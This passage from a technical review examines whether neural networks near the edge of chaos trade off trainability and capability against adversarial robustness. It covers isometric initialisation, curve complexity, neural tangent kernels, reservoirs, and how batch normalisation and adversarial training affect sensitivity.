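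The most extreme demonstration used convolutional networks, which compute each pixel's new values from a small patch of pixels around it. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained tanh networks of this kind with up to 10,000 layers, without residual connections or batch normalisation, the two standard aids for training deep networks. At 4,000 layers on MNIST, a network with Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy after about 60 passes through the data, while one with orthogonal weights exceeded 60% after one pass and reached 95% after about seven.

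Orthogonal weights alone did not give good results on new images. If a layer's starting weights are spread evenly over the patch, each pixel partly averages its neighbours, and thousands of such layers erase spatial detail even at a gain of 1. On CIFAR-10, a 2,048-layer network with such weights reached only about 70% on test images. Xiao and colleagues therefore put all the starting weight on the centre of the patch, so that no layer mixes neighbouring pixels at the start of training. In this design, which they called Delta-Orthogonal, the central weights form an orthogonal matrix that acts on the list of numbers stored for that pixel. Delta-Orthogonal networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers all learned in about the same number of passes, and the deepest reached 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

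The extra depth did not improve accuracy. A 50-layer network reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, helped by keeping the images at full resolution, which would have required too much computation in the very deep networks. Xiao and colleagues concluded that test accuracy levels off after some tens or hundreds of layers, and that residual connections and normalisation probably do more than make training possible. Isometry therefore removes an obstacle to training deep networks but does not by itself make them more capable.

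### The edge of chaos without strong amplification

This weakens premise 2 of the tradeoff argument, that networks near chaos are sensitive to small changes. Two linear networks of 100 layers can both have a gain of exactly 1, while one stretches its worst direction by a factor of 16.5 and the other stretches nothing. So being at the edge of chaos doesn't determine how much a network can amplify an attacker's small change. A network also doesn't have to amplify any direction strongly to be trainable. In these experiments, the networks whose largest singular values were closest to 1 trained fastest.

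An isometric network is not necessarily robust, because it preserves the length of disturbances as well as useful signals. A network in the ordered phase would shrink both. Whether a disturbance of a given length changes the network's answer also depends on the margin, which is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, and isometry doesn't guarantee a large margin.

A classifier has to ignore some differences between inputs, such as the exact slant of a handwritten digit. An isometric network can do this by folding. For example, the function |y| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it preserves the length of small changes, yet it sends 3 and −3 to the same point. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) discusses a less drastic nonlinearity that sorts the activations in pairs. Sorting only reorders numbers, so with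 orthogonal weights the network is isometric at almost every input. Anil, Lucas and Grosse had earlier proved that such networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. So isometry does not force these networks to be nearly linear, as it does with tanh. However, folds cannot damp a small disturbance that stays on one side of them.

### What training does to isometry

*Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nearly all of this theory describes networks at initialisation. Ordinary training then changes the weights without constraining them to stay orthogonal.

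In 2017, Pennington and colleagues tracked the singular values of orthogonal tanh networks during training and found that isometry lasted for some time. Networks that started with slightly larger signals, and hence slightly less isometry, stayed better conditioned later than those that started as close to isometry as possible. The networks with larger initial signals also learned fastest and did best on new images.

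Isometry should eventually give way because most tasks depend on some features of the input much more than on others, and a network that fits such a task has to respond unequally. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simplified network with 10 layers of 64 units, where a fixed pattern of switches replaces the nonlinearity. The network was trained to match a random linear map that responds to only ten directions, so it had to shrink the others to fit. The leading singular values moved apart as it learned. The paper also cites earlier measurements of trained image classifiers, which often had a few large singular values and many small ones. Those measurements linked this pattern to better performance on new data. If that link is causal, full isometry would be the wrong target for a finished network.

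The case for preserving it is strongest when a network has to go on learning. Rosseau and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks, including 1,000 versions of an image-classification task that each shuffled the pixels differently. Networks under ordinary training gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks in this setting. The researchers link the loss to growing weights and a widening gap between the largest and smallest singular values. Their remedy is a penalty on each weight matrix,

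Σ_i (σ_i² − 1)²

where the σ_i are its singular values. The penalty pulls all of them towards 1, whereas a common alternative rescales the weights and so fixes only their mean square. Networks trained with it kept learning and matched or beat the other methods tested, for a few percent more computing time. Too strong a penalty began to interfere with the tasks themselves. With ReLU units, moreover, it controls only the weights, and the network still loses whatever directions the inactive units delete.

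There is little evidence on transformers. Rosseau and colleagues expect residual connections to keep a language model near isometry at the start of training, and expect the model to move away from it as the layers' contributions grow. They tested the penalty on a four-block transformer, again using shuffled images. The penalty narrowed the gap between the largest and smallest singular values of the input-output Jacobian, but they describe the test as preliminary and leave deeper models and language-model training to future work.

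## Whether capable networks need to be near chaos

Premise 1 of the tradeoff argument, that capable networks must be near chaos, combines three claims, about how complicated a function a network computes before training, how easily it trains, and how well it performs afterwards. These properties don't always go together. For example, a network deep in the chaotic phase can learn every training example and still do no better than chance on new ones.

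### How random networks bend a curve

The claim about complexity comes from Poole and colleagues, who followed a circle of inputs through a random tanh network. Each layer turns the circle into a new closed curve. They tracked the curve's length, its curvature (how sharply it bends at a given point) and its total turning. Total turning is the angle the direction of travel rotates through on one trip around the curve, which is one full turn for a circle.

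Length alone is a poor measure of complexity, because enlarging a circle makes it longer but no less simple. Enlarging also makes each part of the circle flatter, and the two effects cancel in the total turning. A nonlinear layer upsets this balance. In the mean-field theory, each layer multiplies the curve's squared length by the gain χ1 and changes its squared curvature k² by the rule

k² → k²/χ1 + 3χ2/χ1²

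where χ2 is the counterpart of χ1 for the second derivative of the nonlinearity. Dividing k² by χ1 accounts for the flattening of old bends, and the added term is new bending from the curved shape of tanh. In the chaotic phase, length grows exponentially with depth while curvature settles at a constant value, so total turning grows exponentially too.

At the edge itself, the same equations give much slower growth. In tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05 and a gain of 1, the number of full turns in the curve grows as the square root of depth and reaches about 10 after 100 layers. With a gain of 1.1, it reaches about 470 at that depth, and with a gain of 0.9, it never exceeds about 2.4. Complexity therefore grows exponentially with depth only in the chaotic phase, not at the edge.

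Poole and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer cannot match this growth. The output of a tanh unit stays between −1 and 1, and it can rise and fall only once on one trip around the circle. The length of the resulting curve, normalized for the number of units, therefore grows at most as the square root of the width. They then fitted a random function using the outputs of random networks. Deeper networks fit it more closely, but widening a network with one hidden layer to 10,000 units did not help it capture the function's rapid variations.

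This is an advantage of depth, but in that test only a final linear layer was fitted to the task. Ordinary training changes the weights in every layer, so a network that starts out computing a simple function may end up computing a more complex one.

### Ordinary ReLU networks do not stretch curves

Later papers claimed that length also grows exponentially in ReLU networks, and used this to explain why deep networks are powerful. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, showed that this is false for He initialisation, the usual starting rule, which puts a ReLU network at a gain of 1. Averaged over the random weights, the length of the output curve divided by that of the input curve is approximately

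√(n_out/n_in) · exp(−(5/8) Σ_l 1/n_l)

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs and n_l is the width of hidden layer l. Adding layers can only lower this value. If a network has as many outputs as inputs, 100 hidden layers of 100 units shorten a curve to a little over half its length, and 100 layers of 10,000 units leave it almost unchanged. The variance has a bound that doesn't depend on depth, so the average doesn't hide a large group of networks that stretch curves enormously.

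A misprint helped spread the mistaken belief that length grows with depth. A theorem published in 2017 gave a lower bound on length as a constant raised to the power of the depth, but omitted a factor of 2 from the constant's denominator. For wide networks with He initialisation, the constant is about 1.41 without this factor and 0.71 with it, so the corrected bound shrinks with depth and is not evidence of growth.

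Larger weights do produce exponential growth in the curve's length. In a 100-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by 1.1 makes the curve about 14,000 times longer, but it adds no bends because it only rescales the outputs.

The two papers are compatible, because Poole and colleagues' exponential growth requires a gain above 1. Hanin and colleagues show that the ReLU networks people normally train do not start with exponentially stretched functions. They suggest that starting without this stretching may even be useful. Their unproved intuition is that training tends to find solutions close to where it began, which could help explain why trained networks do well on new data.

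### Memorising without generalising

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) separately analyzes each phase's effects on training and on performance on new data. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table giving, for every pair of examples, how strongly a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. In an infinitely wide network, this table stays constant during training, so the whole course of training can be calculated in advance.

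Each eigenvalue μ of the table for the training examples corresponds to one pattern of errors across those examples, which shrinks as e^(−ημt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. Training becomes unstable if η is much above 2/μ_max, so the time needed to shrink the slowest pattern is proportional to the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

Two training examples are enough to show what goes wrong on each side of the edge of chaos. Suppose each example's entry with itself is 1.

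- In a deep ordered network, all inputs look alike, so the entry for the pair might be 0.99. The eigenvalues are then 1.99 and 0.01, and the network learns the average of the two labels 199 times as fast as the difference between them.
- In a deep chaotic network, the entry for the pair might be 0.01. The eigenvalues are 1.01 and 0.99, so the network learns both labels quickly. But a new image also has entries of only about 0.01 with the training examples, so what the network has learned hardly affects its output for that image.

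Xiao and colleagues derived how these effects depend on depth. In the ordered phase, the ratio of eigenvalues grows exponentially, and deep networks become practically untrainable. What they learn still reflects which inputs are similar, so they should generalise if they can be trained at all. In the chaotic phase, the ratio approaches 1, but predictions on new data fade exponentially towards zero. Xiao and colleagues compare these networks to hash functions, which give unrelated codes to similar inputs. At the edge, the ratio settles at (m + 2)/2 for m training examples, and predictions on new data fade only in proportion to 1/depth. They say this slow decline explains why networks with thousands of layers could still classify new images when they started at the edge.

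A test of the theory used convolutional networks trained on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, with 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network classified all its training images correctly but only about 10% of new ones, which is chance level for ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but networks generalised better.

Schoenholz and colleagues found in 2016 that networks far into the chaotic phase did not train. The learning rate probably accounts for much of the difference between this result and that of Xiao and colleagues. In theory, the highest usable rate falls exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase, and Xiao and colleagues set each network's rate accordingly.

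For very deep plain networks, then, the edge of chaos is the best compromise between trainability and generalisation. This claim is weaker than premise 1, because the drawbacks of the ordered phase build up with depth and can be remedied in other ways. For example, Xiao and colleagues calculated that applying dropout just before the output can stop the ratio of eigenvalues from growing without limit.

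The theory is also less reliable for chaotic networks of realistic width. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the kernel hardly changes during training in the ordered phase at any depth, but changes substantially in deep chaotic networks. The theory therefore applies to chaotic networks only if they are shallow relative to their width. The same experiments confirmed the problem with ordered networks, since most of those with 20 layers could not reach a low training error.

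Starting at the edge of chaos doesn't guarantee good training. In *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023) trained 100-layer tanh networks on MNIST from many points along the edge. At typical learning rates, accuracy dropped once the weight variance exceeded about 2.5, because large weights push most units into the flat parts of tanh. With lower learning rates, the drop came at larger weights, but training took longer. They conclude that starting at the edge is necessary but not sufficient for the best training of such networks.

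### Cellular automata and reservoirs

The claim about performance began with simpler systems called cellular automata, in which a fixed table gives each cell's next state from the current states of the cells around it. Langton (1990) studied these in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos* and argued that computation requires a system to store, transmit and modify information, and that conditions for this are best near a phase transition.

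*Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) describes how Langton located the transition by sorting the tables according to λ, the share of entries that lead to any state other than a chosen resting state. As λ rises from zero, typical automata settle into a fixed pattern, then into repeating patterns, then into long-lived irregular ones, and finally into apparent randomness. The critical value of λ lies just before the random behaviour begins. Two-state automata have a second critical value on the other side of 1/2.

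In 1988 Norman Packard tested whether evolution favours the critical values of λ. He used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines them, to breed automata that could tell whether a row of cells started with more 1s or more 0s. The surviving rules clustered around λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83, close to the critical values, and Packard took this as support for the hypothesis.

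Mitchell and colleagues could not reproduce the result when they ran a similar algorithm 30 times, for 100 generations each. Their rules clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57, with none near the critical values. They lacked some details of the original set-up, but modest changes to their own made no difference. They argued that because the task is symmetric between 0 and 1, a rule that favours either symbol will misjudge some rows, so good rules must have λ near 1/2. A known hand-made rule with λ of exactly 1/2 scored higher than any rule that evolved.

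Most rules with λ = 1/2 behave chaotically, but the hand-made rule settles into all 0s or all 1s. So the average behaviour of a class of random systems can be a poor guide to the behaviour of a member that does a particular job. For the same reason, a trained neural network's gain may be a poor guide to how it behaves.

The hypothesis meanwhile spread to recurrent networks. Feng and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Bertschinger and Natschläger, *Real-time computation at the edge of chaos in recurrent neural networks*, among papers that found a correlation between computing power and the edge of chaos. Keeping the network near that edge became a common rule for tuning reservoirs, which are recurrent networks in which training adjusts only the readout.

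Simulations with other kinds of units gave mixed results. Carroll (2019), in *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers*, found that performance at the edge was best for some settings and poor for others. Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, explored why, using reservoirs of 100 units that follow cubic equations. Beyond the edge, the signals of these units grow without bound instead of becoming chaotic.

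In one task, the reservoir received one coordinate of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and had to reproduce another. The error was lowest just before the boundary with some settings, but with others it was lowest well short of it, because closer to the boundary the reservoir's state no longer faithfully followed that of the Lorenz system.

A reservoir responds more slowly as it approaches the boundary, so it has a longer memory but cannot keep up with fast changes. In another task, where the input changed quickly from step to step, this made it less accurate near the boundary. With the Lorenz input, the same reservoir did best at the boundary. Its signals were most varied at the boundary in both tasks, so variety alone doesn't make a reservoir accurate.

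Carroll searched at random for settings of both kinds, so the examples refute a universal rule but don't show how often it fails. In their 2026 review of the field, Jalan and colleagues still describe the rule as widely accepted, and cite Carroll's work as evidence that it doesn't always hold.

### Trained image classifiers

Feng and colleagues tested the hypothesis on trained networks in 2019. An image classifier runs once per image, so it has no long-run behaviour that could be chaotic. To create some, they gave each network a layer near the output with exactly as many units as the image has numbers. They cut the network off at that layer and fed the layer's output back in as if it were a new image, over and over. After up to 500 rounds, they computed the Jacobian J* of one pass through the network at the state it had reached. Their measure is

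‖J*‖/√N

where N is the number of inputs and ‖J*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Like the gain, it equals 1 at the edge of chaos.

In a small fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing, the measure rose during training. The error on test images was lowest after seven passes through the data, when the measure was about 1. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 also performed best near the edge of chaos, after five passes. Further training made both networks chaotic, and they began to overfit, improving on the training images while their test error rose.

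Calculating the Jacobian of deeper networks required too much computation, so the researchers checked whether two nearly identical images ended up apart after many rounds. A 20-layer residual network started in the chaotic phase and approached the edge of chaos as its accuracy improved. A 16-layer DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, did the same. A 40-layer DenseNet stayed chaotic until the researchers added weight decay, which keeps weights small, and dropout. These brought it to the edge and narrowed the gap between its training and test accuracy.

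The evidence is still correlational, though it is striking that some networks approached the edge from the ordered side and others from the chaotic side. Most of the comparisons are between different stages of the same training run, when many things change at once. Weights usually grow during training, which raises the measure, and long training also causes overfitting. Weight decay and dropout reduce overfitting whether or not they move a network toward the edge, so the DenseNet result doesn't show that moving to the edge helped.

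The measure also depends on how the weights are scaled between layers, which doesn't affect the classifier. Suppose we divide all the weights and biases of the layer at the cut by 1,000 and multiply the weights applied to its output by 1,000. Because ReLU preserves such scaling, the classifier's scores stay the same for every image. But the looped part of the network now shrinks its output by an extra factor of 1,000 on every round. A large enough factor puts any of these networks deep in the ordered phase by this measure without changing its accuracy. By this definition, then, a good network doesn't have to be near the edge of chaos, although training may tend to leave it there.

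### Setting the distance before training

A better test of cause is to set the distance from the edge of chaos in advance and measure the effect. Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness*, using recurrent networks of 198 units that read images of handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. They scaled the starting weights by factors from 0.5 to 5, varied the number of connections per unit, and averaged over ten networks for each setting.

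Networks that started at the transition to chaos had the highest test accuracy after 100 passes through the data. Those that started slightly beyond it also had high accuracy and learned faster, but accuracy fell sharply with even larger starting weights. Training moved the largest Lyapunov exponent closer to zero in all the networks, though only slightly in the strongly chaotic ones.

This is good evidence that the starting point matters for such networks, but the researchers controlled only the starting point. Training determined the final exponent, so its movement towards zero could be a cause of good performance or a side effect of learning. The task also requires the network to retain information from the first row of an image until it has processed the last, so it may favour the edge of chaos more than other tasks would.

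Networks that began on the ordered side of the transition changed their internal connections more during learning than those that began on the chaotic side, and they represented the digits in fewer dimensions. The networks from the chaotic side spread the digits over many dimensions, where a simple readout can separate them. When Mastrovito and colleagues added random noise during testing, the networks from the chaotic side lost more accuracy. Near the transition, a network could therefore perform well without being on the more sensitive side.

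All these trained networks are small by today's standards, and none is a transformer. The closest comparison is Giorlandino and Goldt's transformer experiment, where the best starting weights were well to one side of the transition, but it too concerns only the start of training. To run an equivalent test of premise 1 on language models, researchers would have to vary the distance from the edge in otherwise similar models, train them fully, and compare what they can do.

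## Whether networks near chaos are easier to fool with adversarial inputs

According to premise 2 of the tradeoff argument, networks near chaos are sensitive to small changes. If so, a small change to a classifier's input could alter the predicted class.

### The margin and the slope

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it brings the margin, the winning class's lead over the runner-up, down to zero. If the margin falls at a steady rate, the shortest change that does this has length

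margin / slope

where the slope is the fastest rate at which the margin changes with distance. An image with a margin of 6 and a slope of 3 is a distance of 2 from the nearest input that gets another answer.

Multiplying all the scores by ten makes both the margin and the slope ten times as large, so the distance is still 2 and no decision changes. A large Jacobian or Lyapunov exponent is therefore not enough to show that a classifier is easy to fool. Several of the studies below measure only the slope.

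### Aimed changes and random noise

A classifier can be easy to fool without any chaos. For example, a linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where x lists the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image and w is a list of weights. A change of length r in the direction of w moves the score by r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A change of the same length in a random direction typically moves the score only about 1/55 as far (1/√3072), because little of the change lies along w. This ratio depends only on the number of inputs. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 1/388.

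Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved that for an input near a flat boundary between classes, the probability that random noise changes the answer falls exponentially with the number of inputs. They also measured the difference in trained networks. For CIFAR-10 they trained a separate convolutional network for each pair of classes, and aimed changes fooled these networks on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images:

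| Largest random change, relative to the aimed one | Images on which any of the 2,000 changed the answer |
|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 0.17% |
| 5 times as long | 2.6% |
| 10 times as long | 41% |

Adversarial changes fooled a 50-layer network for ImageNet photographs on 94% of images. Random changes ten times as large fooled it on only 2.5% of those images.

The trained networks are still more sensitive to noise than a linear classifier would be. With a flat boundary and 3,072 inputs, at least one of 2,000 random changes, each ten times as long as the adversarial change, would fool the classifier on about 3 images in 100,000, compared with the measured 41%. The difference could arise because the networks' boundaries are curved or because the attacks didn't find the smallest change that would fool them.

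These results limit what we can learn from the gain, because it is also an average over random directions. They also limit what we can learn from noise tests. For example, we can't tell from the noise test that Mastrovito and colleagues ran on recurrent networks how those networks would respond to an attack. Noise isn't a good defence either. When Sutton and colleagues added large random changes to the training images, accuracy dropped considerably and the networks remained about as easy to attack.

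### Adversarial inputs in random networks

Several theorems show that networks with random weights have adversarial inputs close to most ordinary inputs. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that the distance is usually about ‖x‖/√d, up to a constant factor, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of values in it. For a CIFAR-10 image, ‖x‖/√d is about 2% of the image's length.

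The theorems make different assumptions about depth:

- Daniely and Schacham allow several layers, but each has to be narrower than the one before.
- Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A Single Gradient Step Finds Adversarial Examples on Random Two-Layers Neural Networks*, drop the narrowing condition but cover only two layers.
- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, allow any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths.
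- Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, allow other nonlinearities and any width, again with a fixed number of layers.

The explanation is much the same as for the linear classifier. Bartlett and colleagues showed that over short distances, these networks behave almost like random linear functions. The score w·x of a random linear function typically has magnitude about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, because the direction of w is random relative to x. Its slope is ‖w‖, so the margin divided by the slope is about ‖x‖/√d.

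Some limit on depth is necessary because a sufficiently deep random ReLU network can be almost constant, as Bartlett and colleagues also showed. This fits the earlier result that the correlation between any two inputs rises towards 1 with depth. Such a network is hard to fool because it gives nearly every input the same output.

None of these theorems requires a gain above 1. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, derived a formula that shows how the gain enters. It gives the probability that one step along the gradient flips the answer of a wide random ReLU network with a single score, whose sign decides the class:

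erf( ε √( d χ1^L / (π (χ1^L + B)) ) ), with B = (σb²/2)(1 + χ1 + … + χ1^(L−1))

Here ε is the largest change to any one input, L is the number of layers, σb² is the bias variance, and the inputs have a typical size of 1. The function erf rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. The χ1^L in the numerator comes from the slope, and the denominator comes from the size of the score, so the fraction again measures slope relative to margin.

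Without biases, B is zero and the gain cancels. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 0.05, the probability is then 97% in every phase. With a bias variance of 0.01, the formula gives:

| Gain | Phase | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ordered | 49% | almost 0% |
| 1 | edge of chaos | 97% | 95% |
| 1.5 | chaotic | 97% | 97% |

Moving a network from the edge of chaos into the chaotic phase barely changes how easy it is to fool. Moving it into the ordered phase makes it harder to fool, but only because the biases then determine the score and the input hardly matters. The formula assumes that the change to the input switches no ReLU unit on or off, an assumption that becomes less realistic as depth grows.

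These results describe networks before training, when they have not yet learned correct answers that an attack could change. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) point out in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* that the theorems do not cover how training affects this sensitivity.

### Starting in the ordered phase or at the edge

One way to test whether the phase matters after training is to compare networks with different starting weights. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this for ReLU networks in *Robustness in deep learning*, using both theory and experiments. They concluded that depth makes networks more robust with LeCun initialisation and less robust with He initialisation.

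He initialisation puts a ReLU network at the edge of chaos. LeCun initialisation uses half the weight variance, which lowers the gain to 1/2 and puts the network in the ordered phase. The conclusion therefore seems to directly support premise 2.

The theory gives an upper bound on the change in the outputs per unit of change in the input. With He initialisation, for L layers of m units, d inputs and o outputs, the bound is

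√(L³m/d) e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

up to a constant factor. With LeCun initialisation, the same expression is multiplied by (1/√2)^(L−2). This extra factor makes the bound 16 times smaller for 10 layers than for 2.

However, the networks have no biases, so an untrained LeCun network is a He network with every weight divided by √2. This shrinks its scores and its response to input changes by the same factor, so the two networks make identical decisions. The theorem covers "lazy" training, in which the weights move little from their starting values. Training can break the exact equivalence, but we still can't conclude that a network with a smaller response is more robust without comparing margins.

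The claim about He initialisation depends on width. On MNIST, which has 784 inputs and 10 classes, the first term of the bound is about 13 for 10 layers of 1,024 units, but about 0.00001 for 10 layers of 16,384 units. The second term is 0.11 in both cases and doesn't depend on depth. Depth therefore barely affects the bound in a wide enough network at the edge of chaos, as a gain of 1 would suggest. The harm from depth comes from limited width, and a rising upper bound doesn't prove that the actual response rises.

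Zhu and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer on MNIST, and measured their average response to random changes in the input. The response rose with depth under He initialisation and fell with depth under LeCun initialisation. As width increased, it rose and then fell, as the factor √m e^(−m/L³) suggests. None of the initialisations was chaotic. The results show that networks that start in the ordered phase respond less to noise in absolute terms, but they give little evidence of how easy those networks are to fool with adversarial inputs.

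*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy under attack, which doesn't have the scaling problem. The study trained fully connected networks on MNIST from several kinds of initialisation. All reached similar accuracy on unaltered images, but under an attack with a budget of 0.1, the best and worst differed by about 60 percentage points. This is strong evidence that initialisation can affect robustness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the phase, because the initialisations differed in the shape of their distributions as well as in scale.

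In a more controlled experiment, Ennadir and colleagues changed only the variance of the starting weights in networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Larger variances made attacks more successful, with a gap of 5 to 15 percentage points for the larger attacks. The size of the weights is a more natural explanation than chaos, because the networks had only two layers and the gain had little depth over which to compound. The paper also gives an upper bound on the effect of an attack, which multiplies together one factor per layer. Each factor doubles with every pass through the data and reaches about 10¹⁵ after 50 passes. The bound is therefore too loose to be informative, and the evidence comes almost entirely from the experiments.

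Dohmatob and Bietti suggest that a network can remain sensitive after lazy training if its starting weights are badly scaled, because the final network is roughly the initial random function plus a learned correction. Full training can remove the random part. In a two-layer network with quadratic units and unlimited data, they found that the average squared slope after full training is at most that of the target function. The effect of the starting phase should therefore depend on how far training moves the weights.

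### What adversarial training does to the gain

Adversarial training makes a network robust by penalising it for changing its output when an attacker alters the input. Kumano and colleagues worked out how this affects the gain. In their theory, an attack of size ε changes the output of a wide random ReLU network by at most

ε β χ1^(L/2)

where β depends on the number of inputs and outputs and on how one measures the changes. If one measures both by their length, and the network has 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, β is about 1.06. At the edge of chaos, the output then changes by little more than the input did, at any depth. Earlier, a ReLU network of 100 layers at the edge stretched its worst direction by a factor of about 23, but that network had as many outputs as units in each layer. Ten scores depend on too few directions to reveal stretching of that kind. The bound holds for infinite width,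 and measured changes exceeded it in deeper networks even with 40,000 units per layer.

Penalizing the bound shrinks the weights, because the bound grows with the gain. Kumano and colleagues found that early in training, the weight variance should fall at a steady rate, faster for stronger attacks and slower for wider networks. A plain network that starts at the edge of chaos therefore moves into the ordered phase, where gradients vanish if the network is deep. In their MNIST experiments with strong adversarial training, plain 20-layer networks could fit the training images with 512 units per layer but not with 256. Ordinary training worked at every depth and width they tried.

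This is better evidence that the phase matters, because here training for robustness lowers the gain. However, in networks with 10 layers and at least 1,000 units per layer, the measured drop in weight variance was only about 0.1% over the first 2,000 steps. The penalty also applies to the change in the output without dividing it by the margin.

Residual networks avoid the conflict. In the simple residual network that Kumano and colleagues studied, the gain is 1 + σw²/2, which cannot fall below 1. Smaller weights bring the gain closer to 1, so adversarial training moves the network towards the edge of chaos from the chaotic side, and gradients don't vanish. In this case, the changes that limit an attack also help the network learn.

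Width mattered much more than depth for the final robustness of these residual networks. After full adversarial training on MNIST, networks with 1,000 units per layer classified 87% to 90% of images correctly under attack, whether they had 5 layers or 20. Those with 125 units per layer got 9% to 14%. Of two networks with the same total number of weights, the one with 5 layers of 250 units reached 46% and the one with 20 layers of 125 units reached 9%. The lowest figures are about what guessing would give, so some of the narrow networks may have failed to learn the task at all.

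### Depth and the susceptibility ratio

If chaos makes networks easier to fool, deeper networks should be more vulnerable, because amplification compounds over layers. Kent (2022) tested this in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* using the susceptibility ratio, which is the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the adversarial change in the input, averaged over many images and attack sizes. The logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of layers, is a finite-time growth rate in the direction of the attack.

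Kent built plain convolutional networks of different depths and measured the ratio before and after training on photographs of food. The untrained networks received random noise as input. With 32 channels per layer, the results were:

| Layers | Ratio, untrained | Ratio, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2,144 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

Before training, the ratio grew roughly exponentially with depth up to 32 layers, then was slightly lower at 64, perhaps because a difference cannot grow much larger than the signal. After training, the ratio was only 5.5 times as large at 32 layers as at 2, and it was again lower at 64 than at 32. Training raised the two-layer network's ratio more than 700-fold, so training had a far larger effect than depth in these networks.

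Part of that jump is due to scale, since training usually makes the scores larger. The inputs also changed from noise to photographs. In addition, Kent divides every length by the square root of its number of entries, which raises the ratio when a network maps a large image to only 101 scores. This doesn't affect comparisons between networks that share the same inputs and outputs, but it means that at a ratio of 579, the ordinary length of a change grows by less than 579 times.

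In trained residual networks the ratio changed little with depth, at 781 for 18 layers, 893 for 101 layers and 847 for 152 layers. This fits the theory that residual connections slow the growth of small changes. It also means that the exponential growth with depth that chaos would suggest does not occur in the kind of deep network people mostly use.

The ratio predicted which networks were easy to fool. For one attack size, its correlation with accuracy under attack was −0.911. The two-layer network and the residual networks had broadly similar ratios and lost accuracy in a similar way, although one residual network had 76 times as many layers. The slope therefore seems to matter more than depth. Kent did not divide the ratio by the margin here. The networks may have had similar margins because they learned the same task with the same loss, so the correlation might not hold between networks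 trained in different ways.

### Batch normalisation

Kent's plain networks include batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the input to each unit so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over a batch of training examples. Batch normalisation is a useful test of premise 2 because it fixes the size of the signal, so a small difference that grows from layer to layer also grows relative to the signal. In a bias-free ReLU network with large weights, by contrast, the difference and the signal grow together.

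The gain of a wide, random ReLU layer with batch normalisation follows from a short calculation, if the inputs to each unit are normally distributed over a large batch. Half of the units are active, so ReLU passes on half of a small squared difference. The outputs of ReLU have a mean square of 1/2 and a mean of 1/√(2π), so their variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. The next normalisation stretches this variance back to 1, and stretches the small difference along with it. The gain is

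(1/2) / (1/2 − 1/(2π)) = π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.47

Batch normalization cancels the weight variance, so no choice of weights brings such a network to the edge of chaos. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that gradients in these networks explode with depth, and that changing the weight variance or the nonlinearity cannot prevent this. Similarly, in Kent's untrained networks, the squared size of an aimed change grew by an average factor of about 1.4 per layer from 2 to 32 layers.

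Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) argued in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalization also makes trained networks easier to fool. On five standard datasets, networks with it lost double-digit percentages of accuracy compared with networks without it, both under small adversarial changes and under noise. They described this result as consistent with the finding about exploding gradients.

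These results are the most direct support for premise 2, since batch normalisation makes untrained networks chaotic and trained ones more vulnerable. But they do not show that the chaos causes the vulnerability. The gain of 1.47 applies at initialisation, and the weak dependence on depth in Kent's trained networks suggests that much of the layer-by-layer growth disappears during training. Batch normalisation also changes which solutions training finds, and this could affect robustness at any depth. If chaos were responsible, the harm should increase with depth in plain networks and be smaller in residual ones.

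### Ridges between the classes

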